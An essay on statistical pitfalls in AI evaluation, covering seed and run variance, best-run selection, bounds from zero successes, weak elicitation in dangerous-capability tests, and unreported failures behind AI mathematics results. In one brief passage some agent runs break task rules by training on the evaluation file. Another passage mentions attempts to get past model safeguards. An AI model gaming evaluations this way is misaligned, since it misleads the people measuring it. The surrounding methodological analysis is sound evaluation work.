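A training seed fixes the random choices in a model's training, such as the order of the examples. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning learned early how much the seed matters. *Identical Runs, Different Results* recounts that Henderson and colleagues warned about random variation in 2018, and that Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that comparisons with only a few runs per task were unreliable. The recommended practice then became to report intervals, along with averages that a few extreme runs can't dominate. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* adds that researchers made fewer runs because the field had moved to more expensive benchmarks.

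Suppose two training methods are equally good, and a trained model's score typically varies by 5 points with the training seed. A researcher who trains three models with each method will see a gap of 4 points or more between the methods' average scores about a third of the time. Retesting the same six models won't remove this gap, because it comes from the training seeds.

Training seeds can also make the usual error-bar formulas inaccurate, since one seed may shift a model's answers to many questions together. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their seeds and found significant differences more often than expected by chance on a question-answering test, but less often than expected on a sentence-completion test.

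A company that trains a large model only once can't measure how much scores vary between training runs. It needs that measurement if it credits the model's 80 percent score to a new training method, but not if it only claims that this particular model scores 80 percent.

### Recent measurements of agents

Agents' scores vary enough between runs to make small differences hard to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports a typical run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. A tester needs about nine runs of each agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 2-point improvement, and about 36 runs of each for a 1-point improvement.

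Those counts cover only the randomness in a model's outputs. DeepSWE-preview with one of the scaffolds averaged 34.4 percent over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the average has a standard error of about 0.5 points on those 500 tasks. As an estimate of performance on software-repair tasks in general, it has a standard error of about 1.6 points by the formula for n items, and more runs would hardly reduce that.

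*Identical Runs, Different Results* (September 2026) studies a single task in more depth. In that task, an agent improves a program that predicts flight delays, and the score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Six combinations of agent and model did the task 52 times each. A typical combination's score had a standard deviation of 0.0107 from run to run, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst average scores. In comparisons of two agents on the same model, with three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. Telling such agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

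Rankings can still be stable if the gaps between scores are large. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of program optimization, reports three rounds for each of eight agents. Scores typically moved by 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds, but the same agents came first, second and last in every round. The leader averaged 35.8 percent, the runner-up 29.7 and the last-place agent 11.8. Agents in the middle, with scores closer together, swapped places.

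Repeated runs can also show where the variation comes from. In the five runs of *AgentLens*, 60.5 percent of the variance in the quality index came from formal verification, the check that an agent's work reaches a correct final state. The judges' scores accounted for less, so the index varied more with whether the agent finished borderline tasks than with changes in grading.

### Errors outside the interval

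All of these calculations take the reported results as given. If a team chose which results to report, the interval can be narrow and wrong. In the earlier example of 100 equally good prompts with a true score of 70 percent on a 500-question benchmark, the best prompt scores about 75 percent on average. Its ordinary 95 percent interval then runs from about 71 to 79, which excludes the true score. If errors are independent, such an interval contains the true score only 60 percent of the time for the best of 20 prompts and 8 percent of the time for the best of 100.

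An error bar of the usual width also doesn't show whether a score is the best of several runs. The best run can't score below the average, and it can score well above it. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that the best of four runs beat the average of four in all 76 configurations, in one case by 19.4 points.

Selecting the best run can also favor invalid results. In the flight-delay study, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on the evaluation file, and these ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Excluding them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the spread between the averages, so the violations mattered most when reporting the best run.

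More data doesn't correct a biased judge either. Suppose a model succeeds on 20 percent of tasks, and the judge recognizes 90 percent of successes but also passes 10 percent of failures. The measured rate will be about 26 percent. With 2,000 tasks, the interval runs from 24 to 28 percent, which excludes the true rate of 20 percent. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) therefore ask whether developers checked an automated grader against people or other graders, in addition to requesting uncertainty measures and the number of runs.

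The test itself can be faulty. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, though their ranking hardly changed. Hardware limits can also change scores. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the most and least generous computing resources. Rerunning the test with the same limits would not reveal this gap. Terminal-Bench has since used that paper's method to reset the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, and reports fewer timeouts and errors.

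A sound test can also differ from the conditions that matter. The flight-delay study scored each program on a million flights from 2006, so the scoring error was only about 0.0005. On a million flights from 2007, the same programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code.

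## Claims that AI can and claims that AI cannot

Many public statements about AI don't give a rate, so they can't have an error bar. They say, for example, that a model can break into a company's network, or that it can't count the objects in a picture. "Can" and "cannot" cover at least four claims: that something has happened once, that it happens at some rate r, that it happens reliably, and that it does not happen. A single output is enough to establish the first claim, but no number of failures can prove that something will never happen.

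Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, suggests asking what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. They don't match if the company has evidence for one claim and announces another.

| Claim | Choices that make it look stronger | What readers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| It has happened once | Many attempts, a lenient judge | The output, how someone checked it, the number of attempts |
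| It happens at rate r | Reporting the best prompt, dropping failed attempts | Every attempt, the prompt search, the margin of error |
| It happens reliably | Few attempts, similar inputs | Attempts per task, the range of inputs, the rate that counts as reliable |
| It does not happen | Few attempts, plain prompts, missing tools | The number of attempts, the prompts and tools tried, the exact model |

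A model that solves a puzzle on its hundredth attempt has still solved it, but the 99 failures make that success less useful to someone who can't check the answers. The verifier's accuracy also matters a great deal, because over many attempts even a rare judging error can produce a false success, as in the attack tests.

A screenshot of a chatbot miscounting coffee mugs likewise shows only that it did so once. The person who posted it may have tried twenty questions before finding one the model got wrong.

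### What zero successes can rule out

A model that fails a task in all of n attempts may be unable to do it, or it may have a small chance of success and have been unlucky. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 50 percent, ten failures in a row would happen about once in a thousand tests, so they practically rule out a success rate that high. At p = 10 percent, they would happen 35 percent of the time, so they would not be surprising.

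By convention, a tester treats a value of p as ruled out if n straight failures would have less than a 5 percent chance of happening. The highest value left is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

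The bound never reaches zero, and for large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that a model succeeds less than once in a million attempts, a tester would need about three million failures in a row. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, since a model that can't do the task at all would produce the same failures.

Whether a bound of 3 percent is low enough depends on the claim. Few customers would pay for a tool that works less than 3 percent of the time. But an attacker who can easily make 1,000 attempts would get about 30 successes at that rate.

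The bound covers only the prompts and tools tested, because p depends on them as well as on the model. Spreading the attempts over several prompts helps only a little. If a tester makes ten attempts with each of ten prompts and all 100 fail, the average rate across those prompts is probably below 3 percent, but any one of them could still have a rate of 26 percent. The calculation does not apply to an eleventh prompt.

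Changing the scaffold, the software around a model, can remove most of the model's failures. ARC-AGI-3 is the third version of the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports 99.9 percent with a different scaffold. A critic who saw only the lower score might have blamed the model for failures caused by the scaffold.

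A finding of zero successes also applies only to the model tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing whether an AI system can carry out an attack. On AISI's hardest range, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while GPT-6.2 Astra, released a few months later, completed all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

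Large benchmarks yield many items that no model solves. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, ran eight models three times on each of 2,876 items, and every attempt failed on 461 of them. Three failures by one model are consistent with a success rate of up to 63 percent on that item, and 24 failures across the eight models are consistent with an average rate of up to about 12 percent. Some items will look impossible by chance. If every model had a 10 percent chance of solving an item, all 24 attempts would still fail 8 percent of the time.

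Sixty-two percent of the counting questions went unsolved, compared with only 25 percent of those on recognizing contours, and luck alone can't explain the difference. The paper argues that failures shared by many models are stronger evidence of a common limitation than errors by one model. That seems right, though a mistake in the answer key would also make every model fail. The unsolved items were counted before GPT-6 Astra was added to the test.

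### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Apple, made a "cannot" claim that drew several replies. The team tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles that could be made larger. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In a river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

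The team ran each model 25 times at each problem size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per output. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. The team called this a "complete accuracy collapse" and attributed it to fundamental limitations.

Zero successes in 25 attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 11 percent, but that was a minor weakness, because performance still drops steeply if a model usually solves small puzzles and solves larger ones at most 11 percent of the time. The more serious objections were about the set-up.

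*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human co-author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the tests in *The Illusion of Thinking* had missed what the models could do. Some failures came from the limit on output length. A Tower of Hanoi with 17 disks needs at least 131,071 moves, and no model could list those in 64,000 tokens. Some of the puzzles also had no solution, a flaw that *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes in the river-crossing test. The comment concluded that evaluations need to "distinguish reasoning from typing".

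The output limit doesn't explain every failure. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) notes that Shojaee and colleagues had already found almost complete collapse by eight disks. That puzzle needs only 255 moves, and according to the follow-up, 30,000 tokens is enough for it. The failures at eight disks are therefore better evidence for the original claim than those on larger puzzles.

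This leaves the narrower claim that these models rarely solved a Tower of Hanoi of about eight disks or more when they had to write out every move. Critics could work this out because Shojaee and colleagues had published the sample count, the token limit and the rules of the puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues had also filtered out outputs that didn't follow the requested format. Readers need to know how many outputs they removed, since a correct solution in the wrong format would also have been removed.

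### What it takes to call a result reliable

By the same reasoning, if a model succeeds in all of n attempts, the lowest success rate not ruled out is 0.05^(1/n). Twelve successes in 12 attempts are consistent with a rate as low as 78 percent. Showing a rate of at least 99 percent takes 299 successes without a failure.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI ran its 12 tests with the model's safeguards off. The result is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra reliably completes this one simulated attack, if "reliably" means at least three times in four. It doesn't measure how the model would do on other networks, or what people could get from it with the safeguards on.

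The earlier GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of 12 runs, and an infrastructure problem stopped the last one. If AISI drops that run, the result is 11 out of 11 and the lower bound on the success rate is 76 percent. If it counts the run as a failure, the lower bound is 66 percent. Dropping the run seems fair because the problem was unrelated to the model, but readers can judge that only if they know about the run.

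A reliability claim should also specify the user. A 78 percent success rate may satisfy an attacker, but it would not satisfy a company that wants an agent to pay its staff. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that testers should assess reliability for specified users and conditions of use, as software engineers have long done. Zhao distinguishes this from testing to find faults, which uses strange and difficult inputs. Testers estimating reliability should instead choose inputs that represent what users will send. These may reveal fewer unknown faults, but they give stronger evidence of how the system will perform for those users.

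### Humanity's First Exam

The most direct recent test of consistency is *Humanity's First Exam*, which came from Google in November 2026. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started from widely shared posts about AI systems failing easy questions. They sorted the failures by skill, such as counting objects or following a strict instruction, and wrote new questions for each skill. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related variants. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

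The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When one success in four tries was enough, they scored 100 percent. The strictest score counted a family of four question variants only if the model answered every variant correctly in all four runs. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on this measure, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Across all 18 models, the gap between the most generous and the strictest score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

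A family passes the strictest measure only if the model answers correctly 16 times in a row. If 97 percent of answers were right and errors were independent, 61 percent of families would pass. On average, these models made no mistakes in about 86 percent of families, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of them. In the remaining 14 percent, roughly one answer in five was wrong. Users would have trouble avoiding those questions because all the questions look easy.

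*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) draws a similar contrast using variations of each question. Its "best-case accuracy" counts a question as correct if the model gets any variation right, and its "reliable accuracy" counts it only if the model gets all of them right.

The way the Google team chose its questions lowered the scores. In May and June 2026 it ran each candidate question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 outputs was wrong. A question that models get right 99 percent of the time has an 18 percent chance of being kept, while one they get right 80 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance. Reviewers also required that a failure on the question look absurd. The 85.8 percent therefore probably understates how consistent the models are on ordinary easy questions, but calculating by how much would require testing a set chosen in a different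 way.

Small error rates still matter when an agent has to take many steps. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) notes that a model with 96 to 98 percent accuracy can fail most tasks that need a long series of right answers. At 97 percent accuracy per step, a 23-step task is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed if errors are independent and can't be corrected.

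### Weak tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers test new models for abilities that could help someone build a weapon, attack computer systems or automate AI research. They use low scores to argue that a model is safe to release. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, objected that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rarely explained why their results indicated safety or what results would change their minds. He also argued that poor elicitation made the models look weaker than they were.

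Some of his examples depend on the number of attempts. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It then recalculated the score to give the model several attempts and got about 0.72. If the score were a plain success rate, eight independent attempts at 15 percent each would produce that rise.

Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. It reasoned that developers could probably improve a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time until it succeeds much more often. By the time of Stein-Perlman's post, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving their models one attempt at AI research tasks, and a model with a 10 percent success rate fails a single attempt nine times out of ten.

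Other examples concern how well the tests were set up. Meta's model did poorly on some cyber tests, and when other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5 to 100 percent. Stein-Perlman adds that the model still didn't have dangerous cyber abilities, so Meta reached a correct conclusion from bad evidence. Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of a research-engineering benchmark, while the independent testing group METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic noted that the two results were not directly comparable.

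Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. They show that weak elicitation has happened at several companies, but not how often.

He also quotes Google DeepMind's reason for concluding that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". This means only that the model does not help reliably or fully. A model that helped one time in five would fit the description, but it might still be useful to someone who kept asking and could recognize good advice.

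Anthropic said in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it might have obtained "slightly better model performance" in some evaluations with standard techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought, in which the model reasons step by step. It judged the risk minimal because the models were far from the thresholds at which its policy would require stronger safeguards. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's stress-testing team called the under-elicitation "significant" but wrote that better elicitation was unlikely to close the large distance to the thresholds.

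A safety margin can justify a weak test if the tester knows roughly how much a stronger one would raise the score. The rise from 5 to 100 percent in Meta's case suggests that testers can badly misjudge that increase. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as of July 2026, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports with some redactions and aims to have credible outside parties review them.

AISI describes its own practice in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which cites research where elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Its testers follow a checklist that covers setting a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing obvious failures and trying every prompting technique that might help, such as producing several answers and choosing the best, or having several copies of a model criticize one another. They report negative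 results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

AISI also uses these experiments to model attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A claim that a model can't help with a task may be true for a novice with a chatbot but false for an expert team with its own software.

### Who gains from which choice

A developer that releases a model often makes both "can" and "cannot" claims about it within days. Many attempts, a long prompt search and a strong scaffold help the developer get the high scores on programming and science that it wants for the launch post. For the safety report it wants low scores on weapons and hacking, which are easier to get with one attempt and a plain prompt.

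Results can be checked unevenly without anyone planning it. An engineer who sees a low score in a launch test will suspect a bug and investigate. The same score in a safety test is good news, so fewer people are likely to check whether a broken tool caused it. This is an example of Gelman and Loken's forking paths, because the extra work depends on the first result.

Critics face the reverse temptation. Those who think AI is overhyped benefit from making few attempts with default settings, and can stop at the first ridiculous answer, while those who think it is dangerous benefit from making hundreds of attempts to get past a model's safeguards and counting any success. A critic who holds both views can be careless in either way, depending on the claim being tested.

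Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* similarly allows that companies may exaggerate without meaning to deceive, since it is hard to know how well a model performs. One of its examples is Google's PaLM, which most people now consider worse than OpenAI's earlier GPT-3.5 for most uses. One important reason is that step-by-step prompting, which usually helps a model, often made PaLM worse. Readers who trusted the press release would have misjudged how the two models compared.

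### Equal disclosure or equal effort

One remedy would be for developers to disclose the same details for launch scores and safety tests, including the number of attempts, prompts, tools and aggregation rule. Readers could then see, for example, that a model had 32 tries at a science question and one try at a hacking task, and could calculate an upper bound on the success rate from any run of failures. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends greater transparency about the chemical and biological tests in recent reports.

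Disclosing the sampling procedure doesn't show what a better prompt would have found. "One attempt, plain prompt, no tools" may be a complete and honest description of a test, but readers may still be unable to conclude much from a failure.

The alternative is equal effort, meaning that a developer looking for dangerous abilities would use at least the techniques behind its best launch scores. It already has the scaffold and prompts, so much of the added cost would be computing. But launch-level effort isn't always right for a safety test, because a lone criminal has fewer resources than a developer and a government may have more. Reliability claims need many runs of one fixed set-up rather than more searching for the best result, because picking the best of several outputs hides the failures that the test should count.

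Disclosure is probably enough for claims of success. If a company says its model solved a task, readers who know how many attempts the model made can discount the result themselves. A claim that a model can't do something dangerous also requires a minimum level of testing effort, and the developer's own launch configuration is a reasonable minimum.

Critics who say that AI can't do something should take similar care. They should test a current model with its usual tools, try more than one prompt, and make enough attempts to support the claim. For example, ruling out a 10 percent success rate with 95 percent confidence takes 29 attempts without a success.

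Outsiders can't easily judge effort from a written description. Researchers exposed the weakness of Meta's cyber tests by running them again, which required the tasks and a model.

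## AI solutions to open mathematics problems and the missing count of failures

Outsiders can check a published mathematical proof without access to the model that wrote it, which makes mathematics one of the easiest fields in which to confirm an AI success. But a proof gives no information about the problems on which the same model failed, so readers can't tell whether it proves one theorem in two or one in a hundred, or how much money was spent on the attempts.

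### What a checked proof settles

Many AI results now come with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The check depends only on the proof, so if a proof passes, the failed attempts before it don't matter. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the AI results up to July 2026 an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

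Lean checks a proof against a formal statement of the problem, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the original question. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a problem in which the word "density" has three possible meanings. An AI agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and the third version is still open. Mathematicians could therefore disagree about whether the agent solved the problem even if all its proofs are correct.

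Writing a proof in Lean can also take far more work than finding it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof is 18 pages long, but the Lean version is 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite.

When a proof has no Lean version, people have to check it. First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems its contributors have solved but not published, used thirty expert referees to grade 39 submissions from four AI systems. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

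### Tao and the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems, from minor puzzles to questions that shaped fields. Thomas Bloom, who co-wrote *FrontierMath Erdős*, collects them on a website. As of September 2026, it listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. As announcements of AI solutions multiplied in 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that they gave a distorted picture because people publicized successes and seldom mentioned failures.

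Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of attempts at the problems, which made it possible to estimate the success rate, then 1 to 2 percent. At that rate, a model that tried 652 problems would solve about 7 to 13, and a reader who heard only about those might think it could solve most of what it tries.

A team led by Tsoukalas got a similar rate by running an agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in a public Lean collection. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5 percent. Some problems had several statements, so the nine belonged to seven problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom regard four as unambiguously resolved. Counting problems instead of statements would therefore give a different rate for the same run.

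Bloom had criticized the use of his website as a benchmark because the problems vary hugely in difficulty and in how much people have worked on them. Many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. The average success rate across all the problems is therefore weak evidence of how well AI can solve the famous ones.

Tao returned to the subject in his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, saying that the evidence on AI in research mathematics had mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom take four shortcomings from the lecture and add a fifth.

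The best known of the four is reporting bias, which Tao summed up as "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom describe such announcements as a numerator without a denominator. For example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) presents "a selection of ten results", but Willison (2026) pointed out that there was no news of how many problems OpenAI had tried and failed to solve. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on an unconfirmed rumor that the number was about 500, which would make the success rate about 2 percent.

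Tao's other three points concern resources, human guidance and contamination. Companies often don't report how many attempts they made or how much computing they used. They also rarely publish their prompts, so readers can't tell whether a mathematician steered the model toward the answer. People also contribute when they pick the right proof out of several. For some answers in OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), people chose the best of a few attempts. Contamination means that some or all of a solution was already in the literature, and so perhaps in the model's training data.

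Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody had systematically tried different models on the same problems. Without that comparison, a new model could be the first to solve a problem because it is better than its predecessors, or only because nobody had tried them on it.

### A benchmark with the problems fixed in advance

Epoch AI's remedy was the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom chose the unsolved problems he considered most interesting and difficult, and Epoch runs each new model on all of them under the same rules. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It runs in the same scaffold as every other model, can consult an offline library of papers, and gets no human help. It succeeds only if it proves or disproves the conjecture in Lean. The checking software also rejects a proof that changes a definition to make the conjecture trivial.

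These rules address every listed shortcoming except contamination. Bloom's choice of open problems prevented contamination in August 2026, when none had a known solution. Later models may learn solutions once they are published, so Epoch plans to drop the affected problems when it compares those models.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 problems, or 3 percent, by disproving problem 74 and proving problem 126. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, and neither did Anthropic's two entries, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

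The 3 percent rests on only two successes, and the Wilson interval for 2 out of 68 runs from 0.8 to 10 percent, if the 68 are representative of similar problems. A score of zero out of 68 is consistent with a success rate of up to 4.3 percent, so the scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is better than the other four. The 68 are formal conjectures from 65 problems, and three of the conjectures are rival answers to one question, the smallest number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a color. Proving any one would disprove the other two, so a single discovery could add 4.4 percentage points to a score.

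Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and some changes to the scaffold, and kept them separate from the benchmark score. These are the totals for every problem that Astra ever solved:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
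| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems all failed. Astra therefore solved 7.4 percent of the 68 problems at least once, compared with 3 percent in the benchmark run. Luck probably explains little of the difference. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300, while every success on the other three cost more than the benchmark's $300 limit. The 3 percent result seems fairly stable for these 68 conjectures at $300 each, and a larger budget would raise it.

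The score also measures proving and formalizing together, so a model that found an argument like the one for the unit distance conjecture but couldn't write the Lean version for $300 would get no credit. Bloom estimated that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this caliber by August 2026, but nobody knows how many attempts that took.

### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 was much larger and included statistics on the number of problems attempted. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, describes a public repository of results from an internal model, with Lean versions of many proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and estimates of the computing used. The announcement gives neither the number of results nor the number of problems, but TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge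 its closed model* (2026) reports 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems.

Dividing the 722 papers by 4,000 gives 18 percent, but this is not a valid success rate because several papers may concern the same problem. Even with 372 as the numerator, the rate depends on what counts as a success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed 63 percent of the 372 as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases, and that 42 percent had a complete Lean proof.

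| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The 9.3 percent is the share of problems on which OpenAI got something it thought worth publishing. The 5.9 percent is closer to what most people would call "solved". The 3.9 percent is the share that a computer had checked in full, though a proof without a Lean version may well be correct. OpenAI said it would add more Lean versions as it obtained them. By October 10 it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and Leech and colleagues call repairs normal in frontier mathematics. They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

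The three rates are per-attempt rates only if the model had one attempt at each problem. OpenAI said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). That rules out teams of thousands of agents for those results, but OpenAI could have given the same prompt to several agents separately, with one of them succeeding. If OpenAI had made four independent attempts at each problem, and all the problems were equally hard, a 9.3 percent success rate would mean 2.4 percent per attempt.

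The average success rate over 4,000 problems is also a poor guide to the rate for any particular group. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the results among the "top 500" open problems in a list ranked by AI. OpenAI can't have tried more than those 500, so its success rate on them was at least 18 percent, about twice the overall rate. The model may do better on well-known problems because more papers lead up to them, or the ranking may be a poor measure of difficulty.

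The choice of problems probably also explains the much higher rate in OpenAI's earlier announcement, which Leech and colleagues put at 45 percent. They may have meant a chart that OpenAI published in September. Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the chart as showing the internal model solving almost 48 percent of a selected set of open problems at its best, nearly three times Astra's highest score. The 45 percent and the lower rate on the 4,000 problems can both be accurate. Suppose the selected set had 100 problems, all among the 4,000, and the model solved 45 of them. It would then have solved 327 of the other 3,900, or 8.4 percent. The 45 percent supports a claim about the selected set, and perhaps a comparison with Astra on it. To estimate the model's chances on a new problem, a reader needs to know which set the problem resembles, and therefore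 how OpenAI chose both sets.

AGMAI, an independent advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study, had asked for this information a week before the release in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). OpenAI says that it drew on the group's recommendations. The group asks a company that publishes many results at once to explain how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve. It also asks for the prompts, time taken and estimated cost of each result. OpenAI published the prompts for ten of the 372 results, so readers have to trust the company's description of the human guidance for the rest.

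### What a solution costs

The cost of a successful attempt excludes the failed attempts a buyer would also have to pay for. Astra's two solutions in the benchmark run cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. With further attempts included, Epoch AI used more than $220,000 of computing to solve five problems, or at least $44,000 each. The three extra solutions took an average of about $67,000 each in additional computing, although the successful attempts cost no more than $1,384.

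OpenAI's cost figure for its ten August results covers only the successes. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison understood it to mean up to $2,000 for each problem, which would make the total up to ten times higher. If the total was $2,000, OpenAI attempted 500 problems as rumored, and failures cost as much as successes, the company used about $100,000 of computing, or $10,000 per solution.

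The October results used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. If OpenAI also spent three hours on every failure, the total was about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each published result. The true figure could be higher because failures can use more computing than successes, as in Epoch's benchmark run, where every failed attempt used its whole budget. At least one result was a large exception to the average. This partial step toward the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was one of the most important results in the release and did not come from the standard procedure.

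OpenAI gave a fuller account of its token use for the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company tried all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens in total, more than twice the roughly 130 billion that went into the Navier–Stokes solution.

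That account doesn't yield a success rate because the problems did not get equal effort. After the agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI's staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. They also told separate groups to look for a proof or a disproof, and passed useful ideas between them. Counting the abandoned problems as failures would understate what the system could do with the full budget, but leaving them out would hide that OpenAI chose its target after seeing early results.

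## When selecting outputs is legitimate, and where the comparison with p-hacking fails

When announcements of mathematical results leave out a model's failed attempts, it is hard to estimate how often the model solves open problems, but the omission gives no reason to doubt the proofs it found. In psychology, unreported failures do cast doubt on the published finding, so discarding failures can't be all that is wrong with p-hacking.

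P-hacking makes the reported p-value false because the calculation assumes that the researcher ran a single test. Suppose a researcher runs 20 independent tests where no effect exists and reports only the smallest p-value. The chance that at least one falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, point out that such a search does little to rule out chance, because chance alone would usually produce a result this good. The researcher could have searched legitimately by using a threshold of 0.0025 for each test, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in 20 tests just under 5 percent.

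Gelman and Loken's forking paths can make a p-value wrong even when the researcher runs only one test, because the p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with different data. The correctness of an AI output doesn't depend on such hypothetical choices. If a program sorts a list properly, it does so regardless of what its developer would have done if it had failed.

So an AI claim shares the problem of p-hacking only if it, too, assumes something about the attempts that readers can't see.

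### A search that doesn't weaken the evidence

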